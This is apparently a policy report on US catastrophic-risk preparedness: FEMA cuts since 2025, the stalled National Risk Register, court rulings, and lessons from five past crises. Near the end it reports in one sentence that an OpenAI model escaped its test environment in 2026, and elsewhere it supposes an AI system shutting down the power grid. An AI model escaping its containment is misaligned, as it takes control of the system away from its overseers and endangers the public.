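Sponsors could write the wider task into an AI bill from the start, but the bill would lose votes and take longer to pass. Adding pandemics and nuclear war would bring in more congressional committees. Adding climate change would give Republicans who accept AI rules a reason to vote no, while leaving it out could lose Democratic support. A sponsor who wants an AI law in 2027 therefore has good reason to leave the other hazards for later.

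## The reduction of federal preparedness since 2025

The United States had no standing body for catastrophic risk when President Trump began his second term in January 2025, so his administration's cuts since then do not explain why the country lacks one. The cuts matter because a new office would rely on existing agencies for staff, for data and to carry out its plans. If experienced staff leave those agencies, Congress will have less expertise to draw on in creating such an office. Work it has already ordered, such as the annex that the 2022 Act requires, also becomes easier to put off.

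### Fewer people at FEMA

FEMA would be an obvious place for a federal office on catastrophic and existential risk, and an office in the White House would also need FEMA's planners. GAO's August 2026 audit, *FEMA Workforce*, tracks how many people the agency has employed, hired and lost.

| Period | Departures | Hires | Average number of employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2023 | 2,767 | 3,952 | 22,855 |
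| Fiscal year 2024 | 2,791 | 4,275 | 23,863 |
| Fiscal year 2025 | 4,321 | 2,907 | 25,134 |
| October 1, 2025 to May 16, 2026 | 2,545 | 134 | 21,742 |

More than 4,300 people left FEMA in fiscal year 2025, about 17% of its workforce and 55% more than in the previous year. A hiring freeze from January 2025 to May 2026 made it hard to replace them. In the first seven and a half months of fiscal year 2026, the agency hired 134 people, compared with the roughly 2,700 it would have hired at its 2024 pace. By April 18, 2026, it had 20,968 employees.

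The size of the drop in FEMA's workforce depends on the starting point. Frank (2026), in *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*, reported a 22% drop between January 2025 and June 2026, to 20,300 employees, the fewest since April 2020. But January 2025 came only a few months after Hurricanes Helene and Milton, when FEMA made its largest deployment ever, of 13,500 people. The June 2026 figure is about 11% below the average for fiscal year 2023.

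The cuts worsened a staff shortage that FEMA had long before 2025. At the start of fiscal year 2022, it had about 35% fewer people than it thought it needed, and when the 2024 hurricane season began, only 17% of its disaster staff were free to deploy.

The loss of senior people may matter more for catastrophic risk than the total number of staff lost. FEMA normally has 95 to 100 senior executives and used to lose about 13 a year. Between January 2025 and January 2026 it lost 58. A coordinating agency needs officials of that rank to negotiate with other departments, and a new hire can't quickly replace someone who has done it for years. FEMA also expected about 240 volunteers from other agencies for the 2026 hurricane season, down from 600 in 2025, because those agencies had lost staff too.

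None of these figures shows what happened to the people who plan for catastrophes. About 44% of FEMA's workforce in 2025 were temporary employees hired to help with response and recovery, and most of the rest also spend their time on ordinary disasters. A team of ten planners could have been kept intact or eliminated without noticeably changing the totals.

FEMA also withdrew its strategic plan in May 2025. In a memo, the agency said that the plan contained goals unconnected to the White House's priorities or its own mission, and promised a new plan that summer. None had appeared by July 2026. Officials told GAO that they were waiting for advice from a council the president had set up to review FEMA, and that without it they were "wandering around in the dark". Without a plan, nobody has decided how much of the smaller agency's time should go to rare disasters.

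### Less long-range intelligence

The intelligence agencies have also given up some of their long-range work. The Strategic Futures Group, a small team within the National Intelligence Council, wrote *Global Trends*, a public report issued every four years on how the world might change over the coming decades. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, closed the group and rejected its draft of the next edition.

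ODNI, Gabbard's office, said in a fact sheet that she eliminated the Global Trends report because her team had found that the draft broke professional standards of analysis and promoted a political agenda contrary to the president's national security priorities. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, denied that the report ever had such an agenda and said the country might be less prepared for threats like climate change without it. Other former officials thought the draft's warnings about climate change had become awkward for an administration that supports fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*.

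The fact sheet gives no example of faulty analysis, so outsiders can't judge that charge. The complaint about the president's priorities is weaker, because a forecast can contradict those priorities and still be right. An independent office for catastrophic risk would eventually face the same complaint.

*Global Trends* gave a few officials a regular reason to think about pandemics, climate change and migration together over several decades, though it did not estimate the chance of a global catastrophe. The Senate committee used it in 2022 to support the catastrophic risk bill. Bringing it back would be slow, because analysts usually spent months on each edition under one president so that it could come out early in the next term, and a new team would have to start from nothing.

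Gabbard also cut back the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center, saving about $29 million a year. The center had worked on weapons of mass destruction since 2005 and took on biosecurity during the Covid-19 pandemic. Her office argued that the National Intelligence Council already followed these weapons and that acting on global health was not its job. The first point is reasonable, since a second team tracking the same weapons programs may be redundant, but it doesn't apply to natural outbreaks, which weapons analysts would not be watching for.

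The office also told its research agency to concentrate on near-term problems instead of "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant". This is a poor rule for hazards that might not cause harm for decades, though it is sensible for most intelligence work.

### The policy behind the cuts

The administration wants a smaller federal role because it believes states, local governments and even individuals are best placed to manage preparedness, as the White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) declared in March. Under the order, the federal government would support them and spend its own money on the largest risks.

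The order required the national security adviser to review federal policies on infrastructure, continuity of government, and disaster preparedness and response, and in most cases to move them away from the all-hazards approach. The continuity review resembles one that Congress had dropped from the 2022 bill. The policies to reconsider also included a 2022 memorandum on protecting food and agriculture, the subject that FEMA's plan for long blackouts covers in the least detail. It is unclear what either review concluded.

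Planning for the consequences that different hazards share is compatible with ranking risks. A planner can rank the hazards first, then buy the generators and food stocks that would help with several of the worst ones. The law Congress passed after Hurricane Katrina requires FEMA to do both by developing a "risk-based" and "all-hazards" preparedness strategy, and an executive order can't repeal that requirement.

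Dropping the all-hazards approach would do the most damage to preparedness for dangers that are hard to foresee. A plan written for one kind of AI catastrophe might be useless in another, while spare food and working radios would probably help in many. Ranking risks is more useful for deciding which ones to prevent, and the administration has a point that the government should set priorities there.

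The order gave the national security adviser 90 days to publish a National Resilience Strategy. The Biden White House had published a strategy with the same title two months earlier. The new strategy came out in June 2026, about a year late. White House (2026) announced it as a way to deny adversaries "the ability to hold America and our core interests at risk".

Catastrophes ought to be central to this strategy. In it, the White House wrote that the federal government should focus on events "no state can manage alone", which would include a nuclear war or a supereruption. It also called for simpler plans for "catastrophic incidents". But the text doesn't mention nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids or supervolcanoes, and it mentions AI only as a technology to develop and use. Space weather is one of the few dangers it names that interest catastrophic risk researchers.

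The strategy calls for measuring risk with "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". This could exclude most catastrophic risks, depending on what "realistic" means. Supereruptions belong in the assessment if "realistic" means supported by evidence, because geologists know that they happen, but not if it means likely to happen soon.

Officials who exclude extreme scenarios before calculating their average death toll cannot find out whether those scenarios matter. As a rough example, suppose a supereruption killed one American in ten, or about 34 million people. At the rate in the RAND study, one every 15,000 years, that would average about 2,300 deaths a year. The Texas floods of July 2025, among the deadliest recent disasters in the country, killed over 130. The one-in-ten figure is an assumption, and a much lower one would reduce the average proportionally.

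The strategy divides responsibility among citizens, industry, state and local governments, and the federal government, without naming a lead agency or setting a budget or deadline. Its aims of fewer advisory bodies and clearer roles are fair, but someone still has to decide which roles to keep. By default, that job falls to the national security adviser, who wrote the strategy under the order and must revise it at least every four years.

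### The risk register that has not appeared

The most useful part of the order for catastrophic risk is the National Risk Register, which could help officials compare spending across hazards. Under the order, the register must quantify risks, and those numbers "shall be used to inform" federal budget priorities, among other things.

The register was due on November 13, 2025. Seven months later the strategy still described it as forthcoming, and no public version appears to exist. The White House may have a classified draft, since the order required it to publish the strategy but only to develop the register. But a classified register would be of limited use because, under the order, states and private investors are also supposed to rely on it.

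The table compares the register with the assessment that the 2022 Act requires.

| | National Risk Register | Assessment under the 2022 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order | Statute |
| Who leads | National security adviser, with the budget director | Secretary of homeland security and FEMA administrator |
| Subject | "Natural and malign" risks to infrastructure, related systems and their users | Threats to civilization or critical infrastructure |
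| Updates | At least every four years | Every ten years |
| Intended use | Budgets, intelligence work, and state and private investment | Report to four congressional committees |
| Result by December 2026 | No public version | RAND study in 2024; unclear whether Congress got a formal report |

The register is better designed than the 2022 Act in some ways. It would come out more often, and the budget director would help write it, so it might affect agencies' budgets. But the 2022 Act covers more risks. A register limited to infrastructure could include a solar storm that destroys transformers but might leave out a famine that doesn't damage infrastructure. Read literally, "natural and malign" also excludes accidents, such as a pathogen escaping from a laboratory or an AI system acting in ways its makers did not intend, though whoever writes the register could interpret the phrase more broadly.

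These risks would be hard to quantify, as the RAND researchers found with nuclear war, but the register could give ranges and explain them. If it accepted only hazards with firm numbers, it would cover floods well and nuclear war badly or not at all.

Even a good register would do only part of a standing body's work. It would have no staff or budget, and the next president could cancel it unilaterally. Nobody outside the White House would be responsible for checking the rankings. Still, a published register would let Congress and the public see how the government compares these dangers, which they can't do now, and a later office could build on it.

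### What the courts and new leaders reversed

The cuts could have gone much further. In late 2025, FEMA's program and regional offices calculated that they needed to keep about 23,000 employees. That December, FEMA sent the Department of Homeland Security a plan to keep 11,383. A draft report from the president's FEMA Review Council that month also proposed cutting the staff by half.

That cut never happened. In its final report, approved on May 7, 2026, after three missed deadlines, the council called for a "strategic review" of staffing instead. It still favored a smaller workforce and a higher bar for federal aid, according to a Congressional Research Service summary. Public comments may have influenced the result. The council received more than 11,700, and one outside group found them overwhelmingly in favor of keeping FEMA's capacity.

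By then Markwayne Mullin had replaced Kristi Noem as secretary of homeland security, and in April he withdrew a rule requiring the secretary to approve every contract or grant over $100,000. FEMA started offering jobs back to temporary employees whose contracts it had let lapse in January, and on May 18 it began filling priority positions again. Craig Fugate, who ran the agency under President Obama, told Frank that Bob Fenton, its acting head, had been hiring, restarting training and "restoring FEMA back to regular order".

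On August 7 the Senate confirmed Cameron Hamilton as FEMA administrator, the first permanent one of Trump's second term. Hamilton had been acting administrator in 2025 and lost the job after defending the agency against the president's wish to abolish it (Frank, 2026, *How a fired FEMA leader got a second chance from Trump*). His replacement, David Richardson, who tried to shrink the agency, told NPR that the administration had given up on eliminating it (Hersher, 2026, *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA*). States Newsroom's *FEMA is off the chopping block* (2026) found state leaders relieved but still unsure how much disaster aid to expect.

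On September 11, Judge Susan Illston ruled that the plan to cut FEMA's staff by 50% was unlawful and wrote that its staffing number looked "as if pulled from thin air", according to ABC News' *Federal judge rules Trump DHS plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts was unlawful* (2026). The law passed after Katrina forbids the secretary of homeland security to substantially reduce FEMA's functions or its capability to perform them. Illston found that the law also leaves decisions about staffing levels to FEMA.

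In a separate case brought by twenty states, Judge Richard Stearns found that FEMA had acted unlawfully in trying to close its main program for reducing disaster damage in advance, according to Bloomberg Government's *FEMA's Gutting of Disaster Mitigation Program Ruled Unlawful*. In March 2026 FEMA agreed to restart the program, but two years' worth of applicants would have to compete for one year's money, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

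The statute establishing OPPR, the White House pandemic office, sets no minimum staff, so the office lost all its staff without violating the law. FEMA's statute, however, explicitly protects the agency's capability, and a judge enforced that protection. Anyone drafting a law on catastrophic risk could include a similar clause for a new office.

The protection has limits, however. The clause binds the secretary of homeland security, so it would need rewriting for an office that answers directly to the president. Illston ruled nine months after the staffing plan, when the administration had already dropped it. The protection also depends on someone suing. FEMA had unions with thousands of members and owed money to states, whereas a catastrophic risk office might have twenty employees and owe money to no one.

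### A stronger FEMA outside the department

H.R. 4669 would make FEMA independent again, ending the secretary of homeland security's authority over it. The bill would give the agency "cabinet-level" status, which its head last had under President Clinton, though presidents decide who attends cabinet meetings. It would also give FEMA its own inspector general, require it to carry out research, and restore the advisory council of outside experts that the administration dismissed in 2025.

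Supporters of an independent FEMA argue that mixing disaster relief with national security can weaken the relief, and that independence would give the agency clearer lines of authority, according to the Congressional Research Service. Opponents argue that making the agency independent would take time and money without fixing its most serious problems.

The bill would have both benefits and drawbacks for managing catastrophic risk. FEMA would direct the federal team that responds to nuclear incidents, a job that now belongs to the secretary. A cabinet-level administrator could also press other departments for help more easily. But the bill would remove "acts of terrorism" from FEMA's mission description, and it would put the two officials who share the duties in the 2022 Act in separate organizations. It would not give FEMA the task of comparing hazards. The bill will expire in early January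 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, has proposed something closer to a coordinating body. His bill would put a national resilience strategy and the coordination of agencies into law, according to his office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It would also create an advisory council of up to 24 members, 20 of them from outside the federal government. The bill's title refers to "adaptation and resilience", so it would probably deal more with floods and fires than with engineered pandemics.

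### The plan to leave ordinary disasters to the states

FEMA's partial recovery has not changed the administration's aim of giving states more of the work. On October 20, 2026, Hamilton told state emergency managers that they needed enough money and skill to handle most disasters without federal aid. Hamilton described a system of "national mutual aid" among states and said that changes could begin "in the next six months". *FEMA chief tells states to prepare to go it alone on disasters* (Miller, 2026) quotes these remarks from a recording obtained by POLITICO. The administration had not publicly announced any changes and was still approving aid.

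A leaked FEMA memo then appeared to go further. In *Last Chance*, a November opinion article for Newsweek, Richardson (2026) described it as a plan to wind down routine disaster assistance within six months. Richardson is not impartial, having wanted faster and deeper cuts when in charge of FEMA. The recording supports the general direction, but Hamilton spoke of starting changes within six months, not finishing them. Richardson doubts that the plan will succeed and expects the change to take until at least the summer of 2027.

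The case for having states pay for smaller disasters is stronger than critics usually acknowledge. In June 2026 FEMA was still managing 1,079 open disaster declarations, and staff processing claims from an old storm can't prepare for a worse disaster. GAO has repeatedly found that FEMA's method may overestimate how much help states need. Under presidents of both parties, FEMA has not had enough staff available when large disasters overlapped. If states took on the cost of the smaller ones, FEMA could in principle become the body that concentrates on the largest.

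Critics reply that many states aren't ready. Wyoming's homeland security office gets more than 90% of its operating budget from federal funds, and North Carolina's emergency management agency gets 82%, according to ProPublica. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) expects that transferring costs to states would have major effects on their budgets. According to an analysis covered in CBS News' *New analysis warns FEMA overhaul would make disaster aid harder to access*, the Review Council's proposals would also shift the burden to survivors.

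Others distrust the way the administration decides who gets help. Frank reported that in July 2026 the president refused aid to four states with Democratic governors even though they met the federal requirements. In *Trump's FEMA Is Hiding Who It Leaves in the Lurch*, Stancil (2026) accused the agency of publishing less about aid requests to make such decisions harder to follow. The motive is Stancil's inference, and Stancil writes for the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against the administration.

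In August 2025 about 190 current and former employees of the agency signed a letter warning that the country was losing the progress it had made since Katrina. The department put employees who had signed by name on leave and didn't return them to full duty until April 2026. That is a discouraging precedent for a catastrophic risk office, whose work would include finding fault with the government's plans.

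Mutual aid between states is also least reliable in catastrophes, because every state might need help at once and have none to send. The policy could still do some good, since states that had built up their own stocks would be better off. But no state alone can keep the national grid running or replace a lost harvest.

Whether the plan would help with catastrophes therefore depends on what FEMA does with the staff it frees. It could move them to planning for events that would overwhelm every state, or it could let the jobs disappear. FEMA's new strategic plan should show which it intends. In August the department promised to write that strategic plan under Hamilton, and to study FEMA's staffing needs once it had an outline.

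## What past crises created and what they left unchanged

Congress moved FEMA into a new department after the September 2001 attacks and restored much of the agency's authority after Hurricane Katrina. Neither change was likely in an ordinary year, and a bill for a standing body might also have to wait for a disaster. Most of the bodies that Congress and presidents have created after past disasters deal only with the kind of crisis that had just happened.

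### How a disaster opens a policy window

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon proposed an explanation for why a proposal can sit for years and then suddenly pass. Problems compete for officials' attention, specialists work out proposals, and elections and the public mood change what politicians want. These three processes usually run separately, and a proposal has its best chance in the short periods when they coincide, which Kingdon called policy windows. Officials seldom have time to invent a solution once a window opens, so they tend to choose one already prepared. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) credits this framework with explaining why the choice of issues often looks random but still follows patterns.

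Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied the disasters that open these windows. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, gives his definition of a "potential focusing event." Such an event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals a danger of worse harm, and affects a particular place or group. The public and officials learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland called these events "potential" because nobody can know in advance whether one will change what Congress works on.

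Many crises don't lead to new policy. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which single disasters tended not to create an opportunity for policy change, while repeated experience of the same problem did. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also attract enormous attention but seldom produce new policy, partly because rival groups fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem.

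Attention to disasters also fades quickly. A 2013 study summarized by The Journalist's Resource examined 927 reports on 11 American natural disasters in five national news outlets. Almost 63% of the coverage appeared in the first 30 days. Excluding Hurricane Katrina, the outlets covered a disaster for an average of 178 days, compared with about 18 months for a typical news topic. In 2014, the number of television broadcasts about Ebola fell from 1,000 in one month to 49 in the next, according to a media watchdog's figures reported by The Hill. The infected Americans had recovered by then, but the epidemic in West Africa had not ended.

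### Five crises and their results

The table compares five crises. The months run from the event to the signing of the law or, for NASA, to the opening of the office. The financial crisis and Covid-19 had no obvious first day, so their counts start when Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008 and when the World Health Organization described Covid-19 as a pandemic in March 2020.

| | September 2001 attacks | Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | Financial crisis, 2008 | Covid-19, 2020 | Chelyabinsk meteor, 2013 |
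|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | Department of Homeland Security | FEMA reform law | Financial Stability Oversight Council and Office of Financial Research | OPPR and the 2022 Act | NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office |
| Months | 14 | 13 | 22 | 33 | 35 |
| Hazards covered | Many in law, with terrorism first | Many | Financial crises | Biological threats (OPPR); many (the Act) | Asteroids and comets |
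| Who controls the money | Congress, yearly | Congress, yearly | Treasury and the regulators, using fees on large banks | Congress, yearly, with no sum reserved | Congress, yearly, within NASA's budget |
| Obstacle that gave way | The president's reluctance; committees' control of the bill | The department's hold on FEMA's preparedness work | Dependence on yearly appropriations | Low priority of pandemics | Low priority of asteroids |
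| Obstacle that remained | Committees' older powers; independence of the FBI and CIA | FEMA's place inside the department | Treasury's influence; party division | The president's control of staffing; no office across hazards | Few for asteroids; other hazards unaffected |
| Later record | Still operating | FEMA smaller since 2025, but a court enforced the law | Research office cut by more than 60% | OPPR without staff for a year; RAND study published | Moved an asteroid in 2022; at work in 2025 |

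All five results took more than a year, longer than a typical disaster stays in the national news. These disasters were unusual, and some stayed in the news much longer, but public alarm alone probably wasn't enough to get the proposals adopted. Official investigations, continuing harm and work begun before the crisis also helped.

### The attacks of September 2001

A Senate committee held a hearing on reorganizing the government ten days after the September 11 attacks. A commission led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, had already recommended a homeland security agency that would combine the Customs Service, the Border Patrol and the Coast Guard. Senator Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the committee, soon introduced a similar bill, as O'Hara and colleagues recount.

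According to Birkland's *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, President George W. Bush agreed to create a homeland security department only under political pressure. In June 2002 he proposed one much larger than Senator Lieberman had, with 22 agencies, 170,000 employees and a budget of over $37 billion. He signed the law creating the department that November.

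The choice of agencies for the Department of Homeland Security only partly matched what had gone wrong on September 11. The attacks had exposed intelligence failures, but the FBI and the CIA stayed outside the department. FEMA went in, although Birkland judged that the emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon had been fairly good. He thought FEMA was politically weaker than the FBI and CIA and less able to rally supporters against the move. A new office for catastrophic risk would also struggle to get what it needed from the strongest agencies.

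The department's responsibilities included natural disasters, but terrorism soon took priority. FEMA lost its preparedness work to another part of the department. Four national exercises between 2000 and 2007 dealt only with terrorist attacks using weapons of mass destruction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026). The first took place before the September 2001 attacks, so those attacks strengthened an existing emphasis on terrorism.

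A policy window can also help people whose proposals have little to do with the disaster. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* (Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, 2024) cites research on how President George W. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney used the political climate after the September 11 attacks to argue for invading Iraq. Supporters of a standing body would have to compete with such proposals, as well as with more direct responses to the disaster.

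### Hurricane Katrina

Katrina struck while FEMA was still adjusting to the new Department of Homeland Security. Birkland argued that the shift in focus to counterterrorism had left the country less able to handle natural disasters. The Bush administration maintained in its review that a storm of that size would have overwhelmed any response system. Both may be right, since a stronger FEMA could have responded better and still been overwhelmed.

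A Senate investigation documented how unprepared federal agencies had been, and Congress passed the reform law in October 2006. The law returned preparedness work to FEMA and required a national exercise at least every two years. Exercises now had to test the response to catastrophes in general as well as terrorism. But Congress left FEMA inside the department, and by 2009 Birkland thought the opportunity for major change had passed because the economy and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had come to dominate the national agenda.

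The exercises show how the government carries out broad duties. FEMA runs them, but the senior officials on the National Security Council's Principals Committee often set the priorities. Of the seven exercises from 2014 to 2026, two were on earthquakes, two on hurricanes, two on cyberattacks and one on international threats. FEMA canceled most of the 2020 exercise because it was busy with Covid-19, yet none of the three since then has centered on a pandemic. The health department runs its own large exercises, so the government may have practiced for a pandemic there. Still, the Congressional Research Service notes that no one is required to coordinate those exercises with FEMA's or combine the lessons.

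### The 2008 financial crisis

During the financial crisis, officials lacked data on much of the lending outside ordinary banks. Congress responded in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council and the Office of Financial Research. The council brings together federal and state financial regulators and an insurance expert, and the Treasury secretary chairs it. The office, which is part of the Treasury, collects data and studies risks for the council.

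Of the five results, this one is closest in design to a standing body. The council looks across agencies and has a permanent research staff, and neither depends on yearly appropriations. But both cover only the financial system.

The research office found things the regulators had missed. According to Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?*, it began collecting data in 2019 on part of the repo market, where firms borrow cash for short periods against securities such as government bonds. Regulators could already see about $7 trillion of borrowing, and a later project let them see over $5 trillion more, according to the Treasury Department's *Office of Financial Research*. This supports the argument that a small central office can add something even when every agency knows its own field. But the work took a long time, with the first of these collections starting nine years after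 the law passed.

Congress tried to protect both bodies' funding by charging fees to the largest financial institutions. The fees removed one source of political control but left the Treasury with a great deal of influence. Notes on the Crises (2025) explains that the Treasury secretary proposes the council's budget for its members to approve, and that the research office's director sets that office's budget "in consultation" with the secretary.

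The first Trump administration laid off dozens of the research office's employees, and the Biden administration slowly rebuilt the staff. The office had 196 employees when President Trump returned in 2025. In March 2026 it announced layoffs that would leave about 70, according to Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026). Managers told employees that the Treasury had cut the budget. Bank fees fund the office, so the cuts do not reduce the federal deficit.

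The Treasury Department expects the office to spend $62 million in fiscal year 2027, down from $100.5 million in 2025, and describes the smaller staff as more efficient. Republicans in Congress have tried to abolish the office or nearly eliminate its budget, arguing that it repeats other agencies' work. The House passed a bill to abolish it in 2017, and Senator Ted Cruz introduced three more between 2019 and 2023. A provision in the 2025 budget bill failed only because the Senate parliamentarian ruled that it didn't belong there. More than 50 former officials and academics, including two former heads of the Federal Reserve, defended the office in a letter to Congress.

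The council has lasted better. It was still meeting in September 2026, when it approved a $9.3 million budget for the following year, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026). But its permanent secretariat is also small, and the Treasury Department planned to reduce it to no more than 19 people.

Funding through fees would be hard to copy for an office covering all catastrophic risks. Congress could charge AI companies or laboratories, but no industry causes supervolcanic eruptions. The law would also need to keep the official most likely to cut the office's budget from setting it.

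### Covid-19

Covid-19 did far more harm than the other four crises. It fits Birkland's definition poorly, though, because it spread over weeks, affected the whole world, and was known to health officials before most of the public. Even so, DeLeo and colleagues found that it dominated Congress and the news far more than SARS, bird flu or Ebola had.

Congress passed 11 laws in response to COVID-19 between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion economic package. The laws funded tests, treatment, unemployment benefits and loans to businesses, but none reorganized the government to prevent another pandemic. That is understandable, because people needed help immediately. Hearings were also remote and votes took hours, which left legislators fewer chances to discuss longer-term changes.

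DeLeo and colleagues finished their study before Congress took up those changes in December 2022. OPPR became a permanent White House office for pandemics, at least in law. The 2022 Act covered many hazards but produced only assessments and plans. Covid-19 probably helped both laws pass by making a global catastrophe easier to imagine, although its role in the 2022 Act is less certain. By 2025, the memory of Covid-19 was not enough to persuade a new president to keep OPPR staffed.

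### Why planetary defense succeeded without mass deaths

On February 15, 2013, an object about 20 meters across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The blast shattered windows and injured more than a thousand people, but nobody died. Astronomers hadn't detected the object beforehand. On the same day, by coincidence, another asteroid they had been tracking passed closer to Earth than many communications satellites.

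The meteor met all of Birkland's conditions. It was sudden and rare, struck one region, and suggested that much worse could happen. Drivers' dashboard cameras recorded it, so officials and the public saw it at almost the same time. NASA opened its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016, and Congress wrote the office into law in 2022.

The meteor helped advance a proposal and a program that already existed, much as Kingdon's theory would lead one to expect. In 2005 Congress had told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters across by 2020, and in 2010 a task force of NASA's advisory council had recommended a planetary defense office. NASA's spending on the subject had risen from about $4 million in 2009 to about $20 million in 2012, and it reached about $40 million in 2014.

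Four conditions made that push enough:

- NASA already did most of the work and could open an office without waiting for a new law.
- One main committee in each chamber oversaw NASA, so committee chairs had little territory to fight over.
- The office was cheap compared with NASA's budget of more than $18 billion.
- Neither party had a reason to oppose looking for asteroids, and no industry stood to lose money.

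The science also helped, because astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their paths, which let NASA set a target and measure its progress. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, showing that deflection could work. But NASA had missed Congress's 2020 deadline, having found fewer than half of the objects Congress wanted. The program's low cost made it easy to accept but also meant that it grew slowly.

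An office for all catastrophic risks would meet only one of these four conditions, low cost. It would need many agencies' cooperation, interest several congressional committees, and cover some subjects that divide the parties. The government's work on asteroids is therefore a poor model for creating a cross-hazard office, although it is good evidence that the government can act before a disaster kills many people.

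### How well the pattern holds

The new bodies created after the financial crisis, Covid-19 and the meteor each cover only the kind of hazard that prompted them. The Department of Homeland Security fits this pattern less neatly, because its legal duties were broad even though its early priorities followed the September 11 attacks. The response to Katrina is a real exception, because the 2006 law strengthened preparation for many hazards. The 2022 Act is a weaker exception.

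Both exceptions relied on agencies that already existed. Congress has been willing to give FEMA broad duties after a crisis, but it hasn't created a new body to compare unrelated hazards. This describes the five cases more accurately than the claim that legislators think only about the last disaster.

Research on how governments learn from failure helps explain why past crises have not produced a standing body. Petridou and colleagues distinguish between fixing a policy tool and rethinking the problem. After the September 2001 attacks, for example, Congress fixed a tool by moving airport screening from private companies to federal employees. To create a standing body, legislators would have to decide that the real problem was the government's neglect of rare disasters in general. A single disaster is limited evidence for that, and an angry public usually wants to know why the government failed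 to stop that particular one.

Committee jurisdiction probably adds to the effect, because a single committee can act quickly on the hazard it oversees, while a proposal covering several hazards needs several committees to agree before attention fades.

However, five cases can't establish a general rule, especially when each was chosen because it produced some result. A fair test would include crises after which Congress did nothing. The cases also differ in too many ways to show which condition mattered most. Planetary defense, for instance, was cheap, nonpartisan and under one agency all at once.

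Congress doesn't appear to have had a serious proposal for a body covering all catastrophic risks in 2001, 2005 or 2008, so those crises don't show whether such a proposal would pass. It did have one after Covid-19, and the result was a reporting requirement. That is only one case, and the sponsors introduced their bill more than two years after the pandemic began.

### The committee created after 2001

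Of the five crises, only the September 2001 attacks changed one of the obstacles, the House's committee structure. A temporary House committee controlled the 2002 homeland security bill, and the House then set up a second temporary committee to oversee the new department and study the House's rules. In January 2005, 40 months after the attacks, the House made the Homeland Security Committee permanent.

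By then the older committees had had time to defend themselves. Experts testified for a strong new committee, but Representative John Dingell, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, answered that the House didn't need "a special committee every time we face a crisis". He had a point, because a new committee for each disaster would divide responsibility even further, but he was also defending his own committee's power.

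The new committee had limited authority even over the subjects assigned to it. It could write bills on port security, for example, but the Transportation and Infrastructure Committee kept jurisdiction over the Coast Guard. O'Hara and colleagues explain that the new committee therefore couldn't act alone on any port bill that involved the Coast Guard.

In 2002, while the September 11 attacks were recent, congressional leaders could take one bill out of the older committees' hands. By 2005, they couldn't or wouldn't make those committees give up much jurisdiction permanently. A crisis may therefore make it easier to create a catastrophic risk office than to give it a single strong committee in Congress, and without that committee the office may have few defenders later.

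### What the next crisis would probably produce

A severe pandemic would probably lead to emergency spending first and changes to institutions later. The president could staff OPPR within weeks, as the White House did on a small scale during the outbreaks of July 2026. Congress might then give the office its own funding and a minimum number of staff, perhaps one to three years after the worst of the crisis. The response would probably focus on biological threats, because past responses did and the office already exists in law. It is much less certain that Congress would protect the office from the next president. A second severe pandemic within a generation might make legislators more willing to do so, but it would strengthen the case for a pandemic office more than the case for one that also studied asteroids.

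An AI disaster would probably produce an AI regulator or a stronger version of the Commerce Department's testing center. Voters already care about AI, and members of Congress have bills ready, so the response could come faster than it did after Covid-19. This prediction warrants moderate confidence because no country has had a comparable disaster, and the result would depend on which party held power and which company or government seemed to be at fault.

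The type of AI disaster would matter too. If someone used AI to design a pathogen, or an AI system shut down much of the power grid, several agencies would have failed together. That might be the best chance to create a cross-hazard office. But Congress could also treat the event as a terrorist attack, a laboratory problem or one company's failure, and each description would favor a different solution. DeLeo and colleagues note that how people describe a disaster narrows the policies officials consider. There is too little evidence to say which description would prevail.

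A near miss can lead to change if people see it. After a close pass by a large asteroid, NASA would very probably get more money, since it already has an office, a program and supportive congressional committees. A nuclear near miss might have little effect because governments can keep it secret. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistakenly reported American missile launches, and the public didn't learn of it for years. A false alarm that became public at once would have more effect, but the military would probably respond by repairing its warning systems rather than supporting an outside office.

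A near miss with AI would be easier to turn into a political cause, but it might not produce a new body. The OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in 2026 was a persuasive example in focus groups, but by early December Congress had not created an AI agency. More incidents could lead it to create one, particularly if they affected people outside AI companies.

A sudden worldwide food shortage, caused by a large volcanic eruption or a distant nuclear war, may be the crisis most likely to show the need for a standing body. Under FEMA's outage plan, no agency is responsible for increasing the food supply, so legislators would find a gap between agencies rather than one agency to blame. They might give the job to the Department of Agriculture, expand FEMA's duties or create something new. None of the five cases is similar enough to such a shortage to support more than a guess.

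Supporters would have a better chance in any of these crises if they had a bill ready before it began. They could start from the version of the 2022 bill that a Senate committee approved that August, which still included the interagency committee, but they would need to add staff, money and some protection from neglect. They would also need to get it into one of the first large bills reorganizing the government after the crisis, before the existing committees and agencies settled on a narrower response.
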